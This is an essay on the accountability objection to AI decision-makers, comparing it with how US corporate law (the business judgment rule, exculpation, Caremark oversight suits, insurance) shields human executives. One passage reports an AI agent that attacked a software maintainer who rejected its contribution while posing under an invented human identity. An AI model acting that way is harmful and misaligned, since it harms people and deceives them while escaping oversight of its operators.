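# How Much Accountability Human Executives Face, and What That Implies for AI Decision-Makers

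## The objection and the meaning of accountability

The accountability objection holds that an artificial intelligence (AI) system must not make management decisions in a company, because nobody can hold the system accountable for them. It concerns AI decision-makers, which are systems whose choices take effect without a person deciding again. A chief executive who reads a chatbot's recommendation and acts on it still makes the decision.

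The best-known wording of the objection comes from a photographed page that supposedly belonged to a 1979 IBM training course. The page reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and "therefore a computer must never make a management decision". Nobody has produced the original. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) collects what is known about it. A Twitter user posted the image in February 2017, apparently its first appearance online, and said it came from internal training in 1979. In 2021 the same person wrote that a flood two years earlier had destroyed the document. Jonty Wareing later wrote to IBM's corporate archives, where the archivist searched the collection several times and found nothing. This is weak evidence against the page's authenticity, since IBM's branch offices apparently often made material that never reached the archives.

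The sentence also appears on IBM's website, where Bonderud's *AI decision-making* credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" and gives no further source. That credit may well be based on the same photograph. In *Beyond Accountability?*, the former Bank of England economist Daniel Davies (2025) calls the slogan "hard to definitively track down" before asking whether it is true. The page is probably genuine, but its date is based on one person's word, and there is no evidence that the sentence was ever IBM policy.

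People still hold this view. In *AI cannot take responsibility for bad leadership*, an opinion piece for Newsweek, the sales adviser Jill Yahnite (2026) wants boards to name a human owner for every consequential project that AI drives. Yahnite worries mostly about advice, and describes the chief executive of a $2 million company who came to a meeting with a chatbot's choice of sales software, which did not suit the firm's budget. In *AI in the boardroom*, Davison (2026) reports a stricter, legal version from South Africa, where, on this reading of the law, humans must make a company's decisions. Directors there who adopt an AI model's output as their own decision risk losing the protection of the business judgment rule, the courts' presumption that informed, unconflicted directors acting in good faith decided properly.

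The academic version of the objection goes further. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that better engineering or regulation cannot remove the difficulty, because nobody can sue an AI system, imprison it or make it feel remorse. They drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. Some interviewees asserted that nobody could sanction an AI system without giving a reason, which suggests that the point seems obvious to people in the field.

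Set out as an argument, the objection is short:

1. Whoever makes a management decision must be accountable for it.
2. Nobody can hold a machine accountable.
3. Therefore a machine must not make management decisions.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the argument supports preferring human executives only if they meet the accountability requirement themselves. Anyone who uses the objection to keep a human in charge is therefore assuming that *human executives are held accountable for their decisions in a way that machines cannot be*. Hardly anyone states this premise, perhaps because it seems obvious. Executives can lose their jobs and their money, and some go to prison. But how often this happens, for what kinds of failure, and at whose expense are questions of fact.

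The blogger Andy Masley also challenges the comparison from the machine's side. In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, he points out that people can watch a computer constantly, rewrite it after a mistake or scrap it, and that nobody may treat an employee this way. Masley takes the slogan to mean that nobody can socially punish a computer. That is true, but punishment is only a clumsy means to better behaviour. One reader replied that "accountable" might also mean able to explain a decision, and that an AI system's explanation could be a plausible story with no connection to the computation behind its choice. Masley and this reader use the word differently, and they cannot make much progress in the dispute until they clear that up.

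### What accountability consists of

Discussions of accountability usually start with Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens complains that the word has become a vague term of praise and defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The objection to AI is about accountability in this sense, which Bovens calls a mechanism in *Two Concepts of Accountability*. He distinguishes it from accountability as a virtue, which a chief executive claims when promising staff to "be accountable."

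When a chief executive's acquisition loses money, the chief executive is the actor and the board of directors is the forum. The directors ask why the price was so high, hear the answer, decide whether it is good enough, and may cut the bonus or end the contract. If the directors could only receive and file a written report, that would be transparency, which Bovens does not count as accountability. Andrew Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same definition to AI and states bluntly that there is no accountability without a sanction. Kun's example is Magna Carta, the English charter of 1215, under which any four of 25 elected barons could bring a complaint to the king, and the whole body could respond to a refusal with force.

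Bovens defines consequences more broadly, to include fines, prison, forced resignation, a ruined reputation, or simply having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum need not impose the consequence itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste and leave parliament to act.

Bovens's definition requires that sanctions be possible, but not that anyone impose them. An executive whom no board ever dismisses may therefore still be accountable in this narrow sense, and how well the arrangement works is a separate question of degree. A defender of the objection may claim either that people differ from machines in kind, because a person can suffer consequences, or that executives in fact face enough consequences to matter. Figures on dismissals and lawsuits bear on the second claim but hardly on the first. A defender who relies on the difference in kind, however, has to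 explain why a consequence that could happen, but almost never does, should decide who gets to run a company.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control. Orders, incentives and rules steer conduct, but they count as accountability only where the actor has to explain and justify that conduct to a forum. By this test, most of what Masley describes is control. Retraining a model or switching it off may protect people better than any hearing would, but neither requires the model to justify its conduct to anyone. Kun's scheme falls somewhere between the two, because it judges past behaviour in order to update the AI system and improve its later behaviour.

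Kun also usually has a person or a company answer for the system. The premise that nobody can hold a machine accountable is therefore ambiguous, because it would matter much less that the machine itself can't be held accountable if whoever deployed it could always be called in to explain. Nguyen and colleagues think that often isn't possible. One of their sources documents an incident in which an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents, attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its contribution. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator. A responsible person may well have existed in that case but could not be found. Philosophers worry about a harder case, the responsibility gap, in which no person could fairly be blamed even if everyone involved were known.

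Bovens developed the definition for governments. The earlier chapter Bovens (2005), in *Public Accountability*, mostly leaves the managers of private firms aside. The definition carries over easily enough, because nothing in it depends on elections. The purposes carry over less well. For public bodies Bovens names democratic control, integrity, improvement, legitimacy and catharsis, and a company has no citizens to vote its leaders out. What people seem to want from the accountability of executives comes closer to these five things:

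- to deter bad decisions, because someone who expects consequences may take more care;
- to remove bad decision-makers, so that the same person cannot repeat the mistake;
- to compensate those harmed, which takes money and somebody with a duty to pay it;
- to obtain an explanation, from a person who must answer questions truthfully;
- to express blame, a public judgment that someone did wrong, which victims may want even when it changes nothing else.

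An arrangement can serve one of these purposes well and fail completely at another. A dismissal removes the decision-maker but repays nobody. A settlement may repay investors without anyone learning what happened, particularly if the defendants admit nothing. The purposes also require different things of whoever is held accountable. Blame seems to require someone capable of doing wrong, whereas a company can remove a piece of software whether or not it has that capacity. General claims that executives are accountable, or that machines are not, are therefore too vague to check unless they specify a purpose.

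### Who answers to whom in a company

The rules differ between countries, but the large American company whose shares trade on a stock exchange is a fair model. Its shareholders own it but do not manage it. There may be hundreds of thousands of them, many holding their shares through pension and investment funds. They elect the directors, who meet as a board, approve the largest decisions and supervise the managers. The officers, often called executives, are the chief executive, the finance chief and a few other senior managers who run the company from day to day. The chief executive normally sits on the board as well. Most of the other directors are outside directors, who hold no job in the company. They typically have careers elsewhere, meet several times a year, and depend on the officers for much of what they know about the business.

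The board can dismiss an officer, usually at any time, though the officer's contract may provide for severance. Shareholders cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but they can vote against directors at the annual meeting and, in many companies, remove them sooner. A new board may then change the management. Directors generally cannot remove a fellow director, though they can decline to renominate that person. Courts can also bar someone from serving as a director or officer of a listed company, normally after a regulator has brought a case. In Bovens's terms, the board is both the forum to which the officers answer and an actor that answers to the shareholders.

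Directors and officers owe their main legal duties to the company and its shareholders, so an employee or customer harmed by a decision will normally sue the company, and the people who made the decision may never appear in court. The company can sue leaders who have harmed it, but the board controls the company's lawsuits, and directors are unlikely to sue themselves.

The derivative suit exists to get around this. In a derivative suit, shareholders bring the company's claim on its behalf, usually against its own leaders, and any money recovered goes to the company. Suppose directors ignore a safety problem that costs the company $100 million, and a shareholder with one per cent of the shares sues and wins back the full sum. The shareholder receives none of it directly, but owns one per cent of a company that is now richer.

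In a securities class action, investors sue over losses caused by misleading statements, and the money goes to them. Suppose the officers of the same company had assured the market that its plants were safe, an investor had relied on this to buy shares at $50, and the price had fallen to $30 when the truth came out. The investor would be suing for having paid too much, whether or not the directors ran the plants badly. The defendants usually include the company and some of its officers, so a company can end up paying investors for what its officers said.

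This raises the problem of many hands, which Bovens discusses. So many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider can seldom tell who is to blame. One way out is to hold the organisation itself to account, but Bovens, writing of public bodies, notes that sanctions on an organisation can hurt the innocent as well as the guilty. The point also applies to firms, where a fine may cost the person who caused the trouble nothing. To judge how accountable executives are, one has to ask each time whether the consequence fell on the person or on the company.

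### Bad judgment, failed oversight and misconduct

What the executive did matters just as much. Bad judgment is an honest decision that turns out badly. In 1994 the American food company Quaker Oats bought the drinks brand Snapple for $1.7 billion, and sold it three years later for $300 million. Its managers had misjudged the business, which can happen without anyone lying or ignoring wrongdoing.

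Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, is an example of failed oversight. Between 2007 and 2015 about €200 billion, much of it suspicious, passed through its small Estonian branch, while head office was slow to act on warnings. IMD's *The three year test* recounts that the chief executive resigned in 2018 on the day the bank published its own investigation, before regulators had reached any formal finding.

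Misconduct is deliberate wrongdoing. For example, Andrew Fastow, the finance chief of the energy company Enron, set up partnerships that concealed the company's debts and enriched him. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Fastow later pleaded guilty to conspiracy.

These differ in what the people in charge knew and intended, which is often hard to prove, and not in the size of the loss. A bank can lose the same billion because its forecast was wrong, because nobody checked the lending department, or because a loan officer took bribes, and the law treats the three cases very differently. The sentence on the IBM page is about management decisions, most of which are honest choices made under uncertainty. The image of accountability that comes most easily to mind is an executive in handcuffs for misconduct, and we can learn little from it about what happens to an executive who, in good faith, pays far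 too much for a drinks company.

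## What the law requires of directors and officers

Directors who pay far too much for a company face almost no risk of being held liable if they acted honestly and gave the decision some thought. American judges and legislators chose this deliberately because they believed that holding people liable for honest mistakes would do more harm than good.

Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware, where two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated. A company's state of incorporation determines the rules between its leaders and its shareholders, even if it has no office there. Suits over these rules go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, where a judge decides without a jury, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court. Directors and officers owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them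 to act in good faith and put the company's interests before their own. Directors and officers who breach the duty of loyalty may have to pay damages, but a director who breaches only the duty of care almost never has to.

### The business judgment rule

When a shareholder sues over a business decision, the court begins with the business judgment rule, its presumption that the directors were informed, unconflicted and acting in good faith. The rule works in steps:

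1. The shareholder has to allege facts that contradict the presumption: that most of the directors stood to gain personally or depended on someone who did, that they acted in bad faith, or that they were grossly negligent in informing themselves.
2. If the shareholder cannot do this, the judge does not ask whether the decision was wise. Any rational business purpose is enough, and the suit usually ends before a witness has testified.
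3. If the shareholder can, the burden normally reverses, and the directors must prove that the transaction was entirely fair, both in its price and in the way they arrived at it.

The size of the loss does not affect this. Ordinary carelessness is not enough to rebut the presumption, though it would be enough to make a driver or a surgeon liable. In Delaware company law, gross negligence means conduct close to recklessness, as the judge Morgan Zurn (2026) explains in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

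The federal judge Ralph Winter gave the best-known justification for the business judgment rule in Joy v. North (1982). He observed that a driver who misjudges a distance and hits a pedestrian will probably have to pay, while an officer who misjudges consumers' tastes almost never will. One reason is that shareholders choose their risks and can spread their money over many companies. Another is that courts judge old decisions badly, because managers often have to choose quickly with incomplete information, and a reasonable gamble that failed can look like a wild guess years later.

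Winter's remaining reason is that personal liability would make directors more cautious than shareholders want. Suppose a company can choose between a project with an even chance of earning $300 million or losing $100 million, and another that will certainly earn $20 million. The risky project earns $100 million on average, so a shareholder with money in fifty companies will want the managers to take it. But a director who might personally owe the $100 million, and who would keep little of the $300 million, will choose the safe one.

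Judges also cite their own lack of business expertise. Michigan's supreme court wrote in 1919, in a case against Henry Ford, that "the judges are not business experts." This is the weakest of the reasons, since judges with no medical training regularly hear malpractice suits and rely on expert witnesses. The argument from incentives is much stronger, but it applies to investors who hold shares in many companies and not to employees or customers, who can't diversify in the same way. It also assumes that the threat of liability would change what directors do, which is an empirical question.

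The rule has a limit, and Winter let the suit in Joy v. North proceed. A Connecticut bank had kept lending to a single property developer, and Winter thought the bank had stood to lose the whole sum and gain only the interest. But few decisions are that lopsided. The rule also protects decisions about personnel. In April 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery applied it to the dismissal of the chief executive of Market Basket, a New England grocery chain, and upheld the dismissal, as the law firm Akin reports in *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule*. The rule therefore makes it easier for a board to hold its chief executive to account, but harder for shareholders to hold the board to account.

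### Van Gorkom and exculpation

In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held a board liable for a careless decision. Within about a year, the legislature acted to prevent similar rulings.

Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, a Chicago company that leased out railway cars. In September 1980 he proposed selling it to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, when the shares traded at about $38. He based the price on a rough calculation of what a buyer could borrow and repay, and nobody had studied what the company was worth. Pritzker wanted an answer within days, so the directors met on a Saturday. They listened to Van Gorkom for twenty minutes, saw no written summary of the deal and approved it after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the merger agreement at a social event that evening without having read it.

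The directors were experienced, the price was nearly 50% above the market price, and a large majority of the shareholders voted for the sale. Three of the five justices nevertheless found the directors grossly negligent for not learning enough about the company they were selling. The directors would have owed the difference if a judge had valued the shares at more than $55. The parties settled for $23.5 million, and the company's insurer and Pritzker's side paid nearly all of it.

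The decision appalled many corporate lawyers. The law professor Daniel Fischel called it one of the worst in the history of corporate law. Insurance for directors was already becoming scarce and expensive, and companies feared that outside directors would resign. In 1986 Delaware's legislature responded with section 102(b)(7) of its corporation law, which lets a company put an exculpation clause in its charter. The clause removes directors' personal liability in damages for breaching the duty of care, even through gross negligence. It cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an improper personal benefit. Nearly every large Delaware company adopted such a clause, and most other states passed similar laws.

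Shareholders have to approve such a clause when an existing company adds it, and they generally have. This is some evidence that they see little value in suing directors for carelessness. The evidence is weaker for companies that already had the clause when they first sold shares to the public, because their investors never voted on it separately.

The statute did not cover officers until 2022, when the legislature extended a narrower form of exculpation to senior officers. It shields them from claims that shareholders bring for their own losses, but not from claims by the company or derivative suits on its behalf. Trans Union's shareholders were suing for their own losses, since they had sold their shares too cheaply. If the company's charter had contained modern exculpation clauses, neither Van Gorkom nor the other directors would have owed the shareholders damages for carelessness.

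Exculpation removes only damages, so some legal accountability remains. A judge can still block a careless deal before it closes, and directors occasionally have to explain their conduct at length. Disney's directors did so in a 37-day trial in 2004 and 2005, after the company had paid its president, Michael Ovitz, about $130 million in severance for fourteen months' work. The judge sharply criticised their conduct but found none of them liable. Anyone who wants a human in charge so that somebody can be made to pay for a bad decision is relying on a remedy that the law has largely abolished for directors' honest mistakes.

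### Failed oversight

The business judgment rule protects the decisions a board makes, but a board can also do damage by never considering a problem. The law on this begins with In re Caremark (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million over charges that it rewarded doctors for referring patients, and shareholders said the directors should have known. William Allen, then Delaware's chief Chancery judge, wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system for bringing such problems to their attention, and that only "a sustained or systematic failure" would make them liable. He added that this kind of claim was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win, and approved a settlement under which the company recovered no money.

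The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the test in Stone v. Ritter (2006), where a bank had paid $50 million over its failure to report suspicious transactions. The shareholders lost because the bank did have a reasonable reporting system. But the court settled what they would have had to prove: either that the directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored the warnings it produced, known as red flags. The court also classified such a failure as a breach of loyalty rather than of care, so exculpation does not cover it. This classification means that a shareholder must show bad faith, and even gross inattention is not enough.

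Directors rarely admit in writing that they are knowingly neglecting their duty, so judges usually have to infer it. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) lists the signs judges rely on: how central the legal risk was to the business, how closely earlier warnings resembled the eventual disaster, and how clear the broken rule was.

For years these suits almost always failed, but Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) gave shareholders some hope. Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Although food was the company's only product, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. Chief Justice Leo Strine, writing for a unanimous court, found support for an inference that the board "failed to implement any system" to monitor it (Pusey, 2019, *Stockholder Suit Against Blue Bell Revived*).

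Marchand did not extend the duty to business risk, the risk of losing money by lawful means. When Citigroup lost tens of billions of dollars on securities tied to subprime mortgages, shareholders argued that its directors had ignored plain warnings about the housing market. The Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim in 2009, reasoning that a court can hardly tell in hindsight whether a board weighed a risk correctly, and that imposing liability would in effect undo the business judgment rule. The main surviving claim concerned the $68 million package the board had given its departing chief executive.

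This limit is newer than the doctrine. *Splitting Caremark's Atom* (2026), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, points out that Allen's opinion asked for information systems covering the company's business performance as well as its compliance with law. Courts have never quite ruled out liability for ignoring a business risk, but according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Should Caremark Encompass?* they have not yet imposed it. In 2026, a Delaware judge again refused to let shareholders use an oversight claim to second-guess investments that had turned out badly (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

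A board may be liable for ignoring illegal fees that cost the company a few hundred million dollars, but not for ignoring the danger in lawful loans that nearly destroy it. The usual justification is that directors have no discretion to break the law, whereas taking risks is their job. Zurn quotes an earlier judge: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." The line is less sharp than that, because companies often do not know whether a practice is legal until a regulator objects, but following a written rule still differs from making a forecast.

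### The board's right to decide whether to sue

In most of these cases, the court never decides whether the directors did anything wrong. Because the board controls the company's lawsuits, a shareholder must either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. Hardly anyone asks, because a shareholder who asks concedes that the board is fit to decide, and the business judgment rule then protects the board if it refuses.

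To show that asking the board to sue would be futile, the shareholder assesses each director separately. A director is considered unable to decide fairly if they gained personally from the conduct, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or depend on someone who gained from it or faces that liability. If this applies to at least half of the board, the shareholder may continue. The shareholder must present specific facts at this stage, when they cannot yet question witnesses or compel the company to hand over evidence in the ordinary way. Most plaintiffs therefore first use a separate right to inspect company records, chiefly board minutes and presentations.

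Exculpation makes it harder for shareholders to show that asking the board to sue would be futile. If a charter clause protects directors from liability for carelessness, a careless board faces no likelihood of liability, so the law presumes that it can decide impartially whether to sue over its own carelessness. Only an allegation of disloyalty or bad faith avoids this presumption.

In *Ritchie v. Baker*, Vice Chancellor David (2025) dismissed a typical case at this stage. A shareholder of the drug company Corcept claimed that the board had failed to monitor illegal marketing, but the shareholder's own complaint described the directors as well informed about the drug. David also found no facts showing that they knew the marketing was illegal. Shareholders repeatedly run into this difficulty, because showing that directors received plenty of information weakens the claim that no system existed,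 and showing that they received little weakens the claim that they knew and did nothing.

### How often oversight claims succeed

Pollman (2019) reports in *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience* that by 2019, more than a decade after Stone v. Ritter, only a handful of oversight suits had survived a motion to dismiss. Such a motion asks the judge to end a case because the allegations, even if true, would not be enough. Aneiros and Woody (2023) describe boards of that period as having nearly unlimited protection, whatever happened at the company while they oversaw it.

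Marchand did improve shareholders' odds for a while. *Three Lessons From Three Years* (Weinberg Center, 2023) counts 21 published trial-court rulings on motions to dismiss oversight claims between Marchand and early 2023. The claims survived in four of the first nine. Lawyers had already looked at company records and judged these suits worth bringing, so the share of all corporate disasters that lead to a surviving claim must be far smaller. *Oversizing Caremark* (Shiman, 2025), the widest study so far, covers every Delaware oversight case since 1996. It concludes that the supposed revolution is "more rhetoric than reality". The doctrine has changed what happens in boardrooms, but courts rarely impose liability under it.

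When a suit survives dismissal, the defendants have a strong reason to settle, but the plaintiffs can still lose at trial. The drug distributor Cencora settled for $111 million after a judge allowed claims that its directors had ignored suspicious opioid shipments to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). In February 2026, the Blue Bell case became the first oversight suit to go to trial, thirty years after Caremark and more than ten years after the deaths. When the trial ended in late March, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) rated a win for the directors as highly probable, even though their testimony about the company's monitoring had raised the court's eyebrows.

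Two suits that survived motions to dismiss in September 2025 illustrate what a plaintiff must allege. One involved Teligent, a drug maker that had gone bankrupt after trouble with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Bonadurer (2026), in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*, reports that for a long period the company allegedly had no board committee for FDA compliance and no rule requiring managers to bring such matters to the board. The judge let the claim of missing oversight proceed but dismissed the claim that directors had ignored red flags, because they had apparently not understood the warnings. The chief executive and the chief scientific officer stayed in the case because compliance fell within their jobs, but the finance chief did not. The demand rule did not apply, because the bankrupt company's administrator was suing in the company's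 own name.

The other case concerned Regions, a bank in the American South. In 2019 its deputy general counsel warned managers that the bank was illegally processing payments in a way that increased customers' overdraft fees. He later sent the board a draft complaint, which said he had lost his job partly for raising the matter. The board hired a lawyer to investigate but left the practice in place until July 2021. A federal regulator found that the bank had known the fees were illegal and had kept charging them until it could replace the revenue. The bank paid $191 million without admitting the findings. In *Brewer v. Turner*, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery concluded that nine of the fourteen directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, which means only that the claims against them had some merit. The evidence was unusually clear, since it included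 a written warning from the company's own lawyer and a regulator's finding of deliberate delay.

### The two Boeing suits

Boeing's shareholders have sued over failed oversight twice, before the same judge, with opposite results.

Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 Zurn allowed the shareholders' suit to go ahead. The complaint described a board that had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss safety. The case settled for $237.5 million, which went to the company. Romanek, in *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case*, calls it the largest settlement of an oversight suit in Delaware's history. Boeing also agreed to create a safety committee of directors, to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and to separate the roles of chief executive and chair.

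In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off another 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and had not put them back. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Shareholders sued again, and on 13 August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. By this time the board discussed safety at every meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders took 95 pages to list dozens of red flags from reports the directors had received. Zurn agreed with the defendants that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is," and thought the shareholders' approach would turn good reporting into proof of disloyalty.

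Zurn treated most of the warnings as business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, or as problems unrelated to the missing bolts. One warning was more closely related to the accident. In 2022 and 2023, managers told the board that workers were wrongly certifying steps as complete, and in the later report they admitted that the company's efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn found no bad faith here either, because managers were still working on the problem.

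Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. Yim, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, think it narrowed liability, whereas Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) describes it as restating long-standing law. The second view seems right, since Zurn could cite earlier decisions for almost every step. Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, add that detailed records of an engaged board are a strong defence. They represented Boeing and its directors, so they are not neutral, but the case clearly supports their point.

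Whether the two Boeing suits succeeded depends on what oversight suits are for. If they are meant to make directors pay attention, the first suit worked, because it forced reforms that the directors carried out. If they are meant to make directors answer for what happens, the result is awkward, because the reforms produced the records that defeated the second suit while the factory went on making mistakes. A board might also hold the meetings and file the reports without caring much what is in them, and a judge reading the minutes years later would find that difficult to detect. Federal suits over Boeing's public statements about safety continued after the ruling.

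*Splitting Caremark* (2026) proposes dividing the Caremark doctrine in two. Monitoring of business performance would become part of the duty of care, so directors could be found grossly negligent in monitoring business risk, though exculpation would still protect them from damages. Monitoring of legal compliance would fall under a separate duty of obedience, and inattention would count against directors without proof that they knew they were neglecting their duty. Shareholders of a company like Boeing would then have a better chance with claims over legal compliance, but they would still recover nothing from its directors for careless business decisions.

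### New laws in Delaware and Texas

Delaware gets much of its public revenue from company fees, and its lawmakers grew worried when Tesla and several other companies moved their legal homes to Texas or Nevada. In March 2025 the legislature passed Senate Bill 21, which mainly concerns conflicted transactions, such as a company's purchase of an asset from its own controlling shareholder. Judges had often required the people behind such a deal to prove it was fair. Now courts cannot award damages or an injunction for breach of duty if an informed committee with at least two disinterested directors approved the deal in good faith, or if a majority of the disinterested minority shareholders approved it. A deal in which a controller takes the company private needs both approvals to get this protection.

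A shareholder of Clearway Energy alleged that the company had overpaid its majority owner for part of a wind project in Idaho. He challenged SB21, arguing that legislators could not take away the Court of Chancery's power to grant a remedy or cancel a claim he already had. In Rutledge v. Clearway, decided on 27 February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It held that the Court of Chancery could still hear such claims, but under different rules, as Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*. The court compared the law with the exculpation statute, which also limits what shareholders can recover.

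Opponents nicknamed it the billionaires' bill, and their best point is that it presumes a director to be disinterested if the board has found them independent under stock-exchange rules, which were not designed to detect friendships with a controlling owner. Defenders value predictability. The law firm Debevoise, in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026), welcomes the ruling as a step out of several years of upheaval over how judges would review such deals. The approvals must also be genuine. One claim over directors' pay survived in June 2026, in what Bongat's *Delaware court splits Foley pay fight at Fidelity National Financial* (2026) describes as the first court test of the rewritten law. In October, a judge stopped Cloudflare's plan to preserve its founders' voting control because, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control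 Recapitalization*, shareholders had a reasonable chance of proving that the committee was trying to appease the founders.

None of this helps directors who make honest mistakes much, because the business judgment rule already protected them. Another part of the bill matters more in cases of failed oversight, because it limits the records that shareholders can inspect mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board presentations. This makes it harder to find out what directors knew. Bloomberg Law describes the restriction as a direct response to the growing number of oversight claims.

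Texas went further in May 2025 with Senate Bill 29, which writes the business judgment rule into statute for listed companies. A shareholder suing a director or officer must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. In Delaware, judges made the rule and could in principle change it. A Texas company may also require shareholders to hold a minimum stake of up to three per cent before they bring a derivative suit. In a company worth $40 billion, three per cent is $1.2 billion, which only a few large investors would hold.

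### An acquisition that loses $6 billion

Suppose a Delaware company worth $40 billion buys a rival for $10 billion. Its eleven directors approve the deal, and three years later the rival is worth $4 billion. A pension fund that owns 0.1% of the buyer's shares has indirectly lost about $6 million and wants the directors to pay.

The loss fell on the company, so the fund must bring a derivative suit. The fund first asks for the records and receives minutes of four meetings, a bank's estimate that the rival was worth between $9 billion and $11 billion, and a consultant's warning that the two firms might be hard to combine. The fund then has to show that at least six of the eleven directors could not fairly decide whether to sue. None of them gained from the deal, so the fund must argue that they face a substantial likelihood of liability.

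Directors who approve a $10 billion acquisition despite a warning are not liable if the deal disappoints, provided they were informed and had no conflict of interest. The warning shows only that they knew the risk and accepted it. An oversight claim also fails, because a disappointing acquisition is a business risk and nobody broke the law. The directors could ask the company to sue the chief executive who proposed the deal, but the business judgment rule protects the chief executive too. The suit ends without a judge considering whether $10 billion was a sensible price.

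The fund would not do much better if the directors had approved the purchase in one short telephone call, with no valuation. This might well be gross negligence, as in Van Gorkom. But the company's charter contains an exculpation clause, so the directors would owe no damages, and the law would presume them able to decide whether the company should sue. The chief executive could in theory be liable for carelessness, since the 2022 amendment does not cover claims on the company's behalf, but the right to bring that claim belongs to the directors who took part in the call.

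The outcome changes if six of the eleven directors who held the four careful meetings secretly owned shares in the rival. Because a majority of the board gained personally from the deal, the fund does not have to ask the board for permission to sue. The business judgment rule no longer applies, and neither does exculpation, because the breach is one of loyalty. The 2025 law doesn't protect the six either, since the other five directors approved the deal without knowing about the conflict. The six must now prove that the price was fair. If the judge decides that the rival was worth only $7 billion on the day of the purchase, the six will probably owe the company about $3 billion. They will probably not have to repay the other $3 billion of the loss, which came from what happened to the business afterwards.

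## Who pays when shareholders sue

When shareholders recover money over the conduct of a company's leaders, the company or its insurers nearly always pay. This is usually true even when a regulator has punished the same people for the same conduct. Directors and officers rarely make out-of-pocket payments, meaning money they pay personally and never get back. The evidence comes from settlement records, because very few shareholder suits end in a verdict. The settlements mostly involve failed oversight and misconduct, since judges usually dismiss suits over bad judgment before anyone discusses money.

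### Indemnification and insurance

Indemnification is the company's payment of its directors' or officers' legal costs, settlements or judgments. Delaware law allows it if the person acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was not against the company's interests. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) explains that almost all listed companies have made a binding promise to provide it. The company normally pays the defence lawyers as their bills arrive, long before anyone has established how the defendant behaved. A defendant who turns out not to qualify must repay the money.

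Indemnification does not help if the company is bankrupt and cannot pay. In a derivative suit, the company may pay the defendants' lawyers but not the settlement or judgment, because that money is owed to the company itself. If a director paid the company $1 million and the company then reimbursed the director, the company would have recovered nothing.

Directors' and officers' insurance fills most of these gaps, and nearly every listed company buys it. A policy usually has three parts, which insurers call sides:

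- Side A pays on behalf of the individuals when the company cannot indemnify them, either because it is bankrupt or because the law forbids it.
- Side B reimburses the company for what it has spent on indemnifying them.
- Side C covers the company's own liability, mostly in securities suits.

Each policy has a limit, and defence lawyers' fees count towards it, so a long legal fight leaves less money for a settlement. Under sides B and C, the company pays an initial amount, called the retention, before the insurer pays anything. Individuals rarely pay any such amount. In a 2004 survey, 98 per cent of companies had bought personal cover without a deductible.

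The most important exclusions are for crime, deliberate fraud and illegal personal profit. Under many policies, an insurer can rely on the fraud exclusion only after a final court ruling that the person committed fraud.

Directors' insurance covers carelessness and much of what judges call bad faith. Directors who knowingly neglected their duty lose both exculpation and indemnification, but their insurance will normally still pay, up to its limit, because they have not necessarily defrauded anyone or enriched themselves.

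An insurer may also cancel a policy if the company's application contained false accounts. Under older policies, innocent outside directors could lose their protection because a finance chief lied. Newer policies can treat each person separately, but the company has to negotiate for this.

### Why the fraud exclusion seldom applies

Investors brought 3,239 federal securities suits against listed companies between 1991 and 2004. Black and colleagues looked back to 1980 and found only 37 securities suits for damages that had gone through a full trial. Judges dismiss many suits, and nearly all the rest settle because everyone involved in that decision has reasons to avoid a trial.

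Losing at trial could ruin the individual defendants, but they normally pay nothing towards a settlement. Chief executives are defendants in 93 per cent of securities class actions, and they usually strongly influence whether the company settles. They can honestly tell the board that settling would save legal fees and avoid bad publicity, whether or not the accusation is true.

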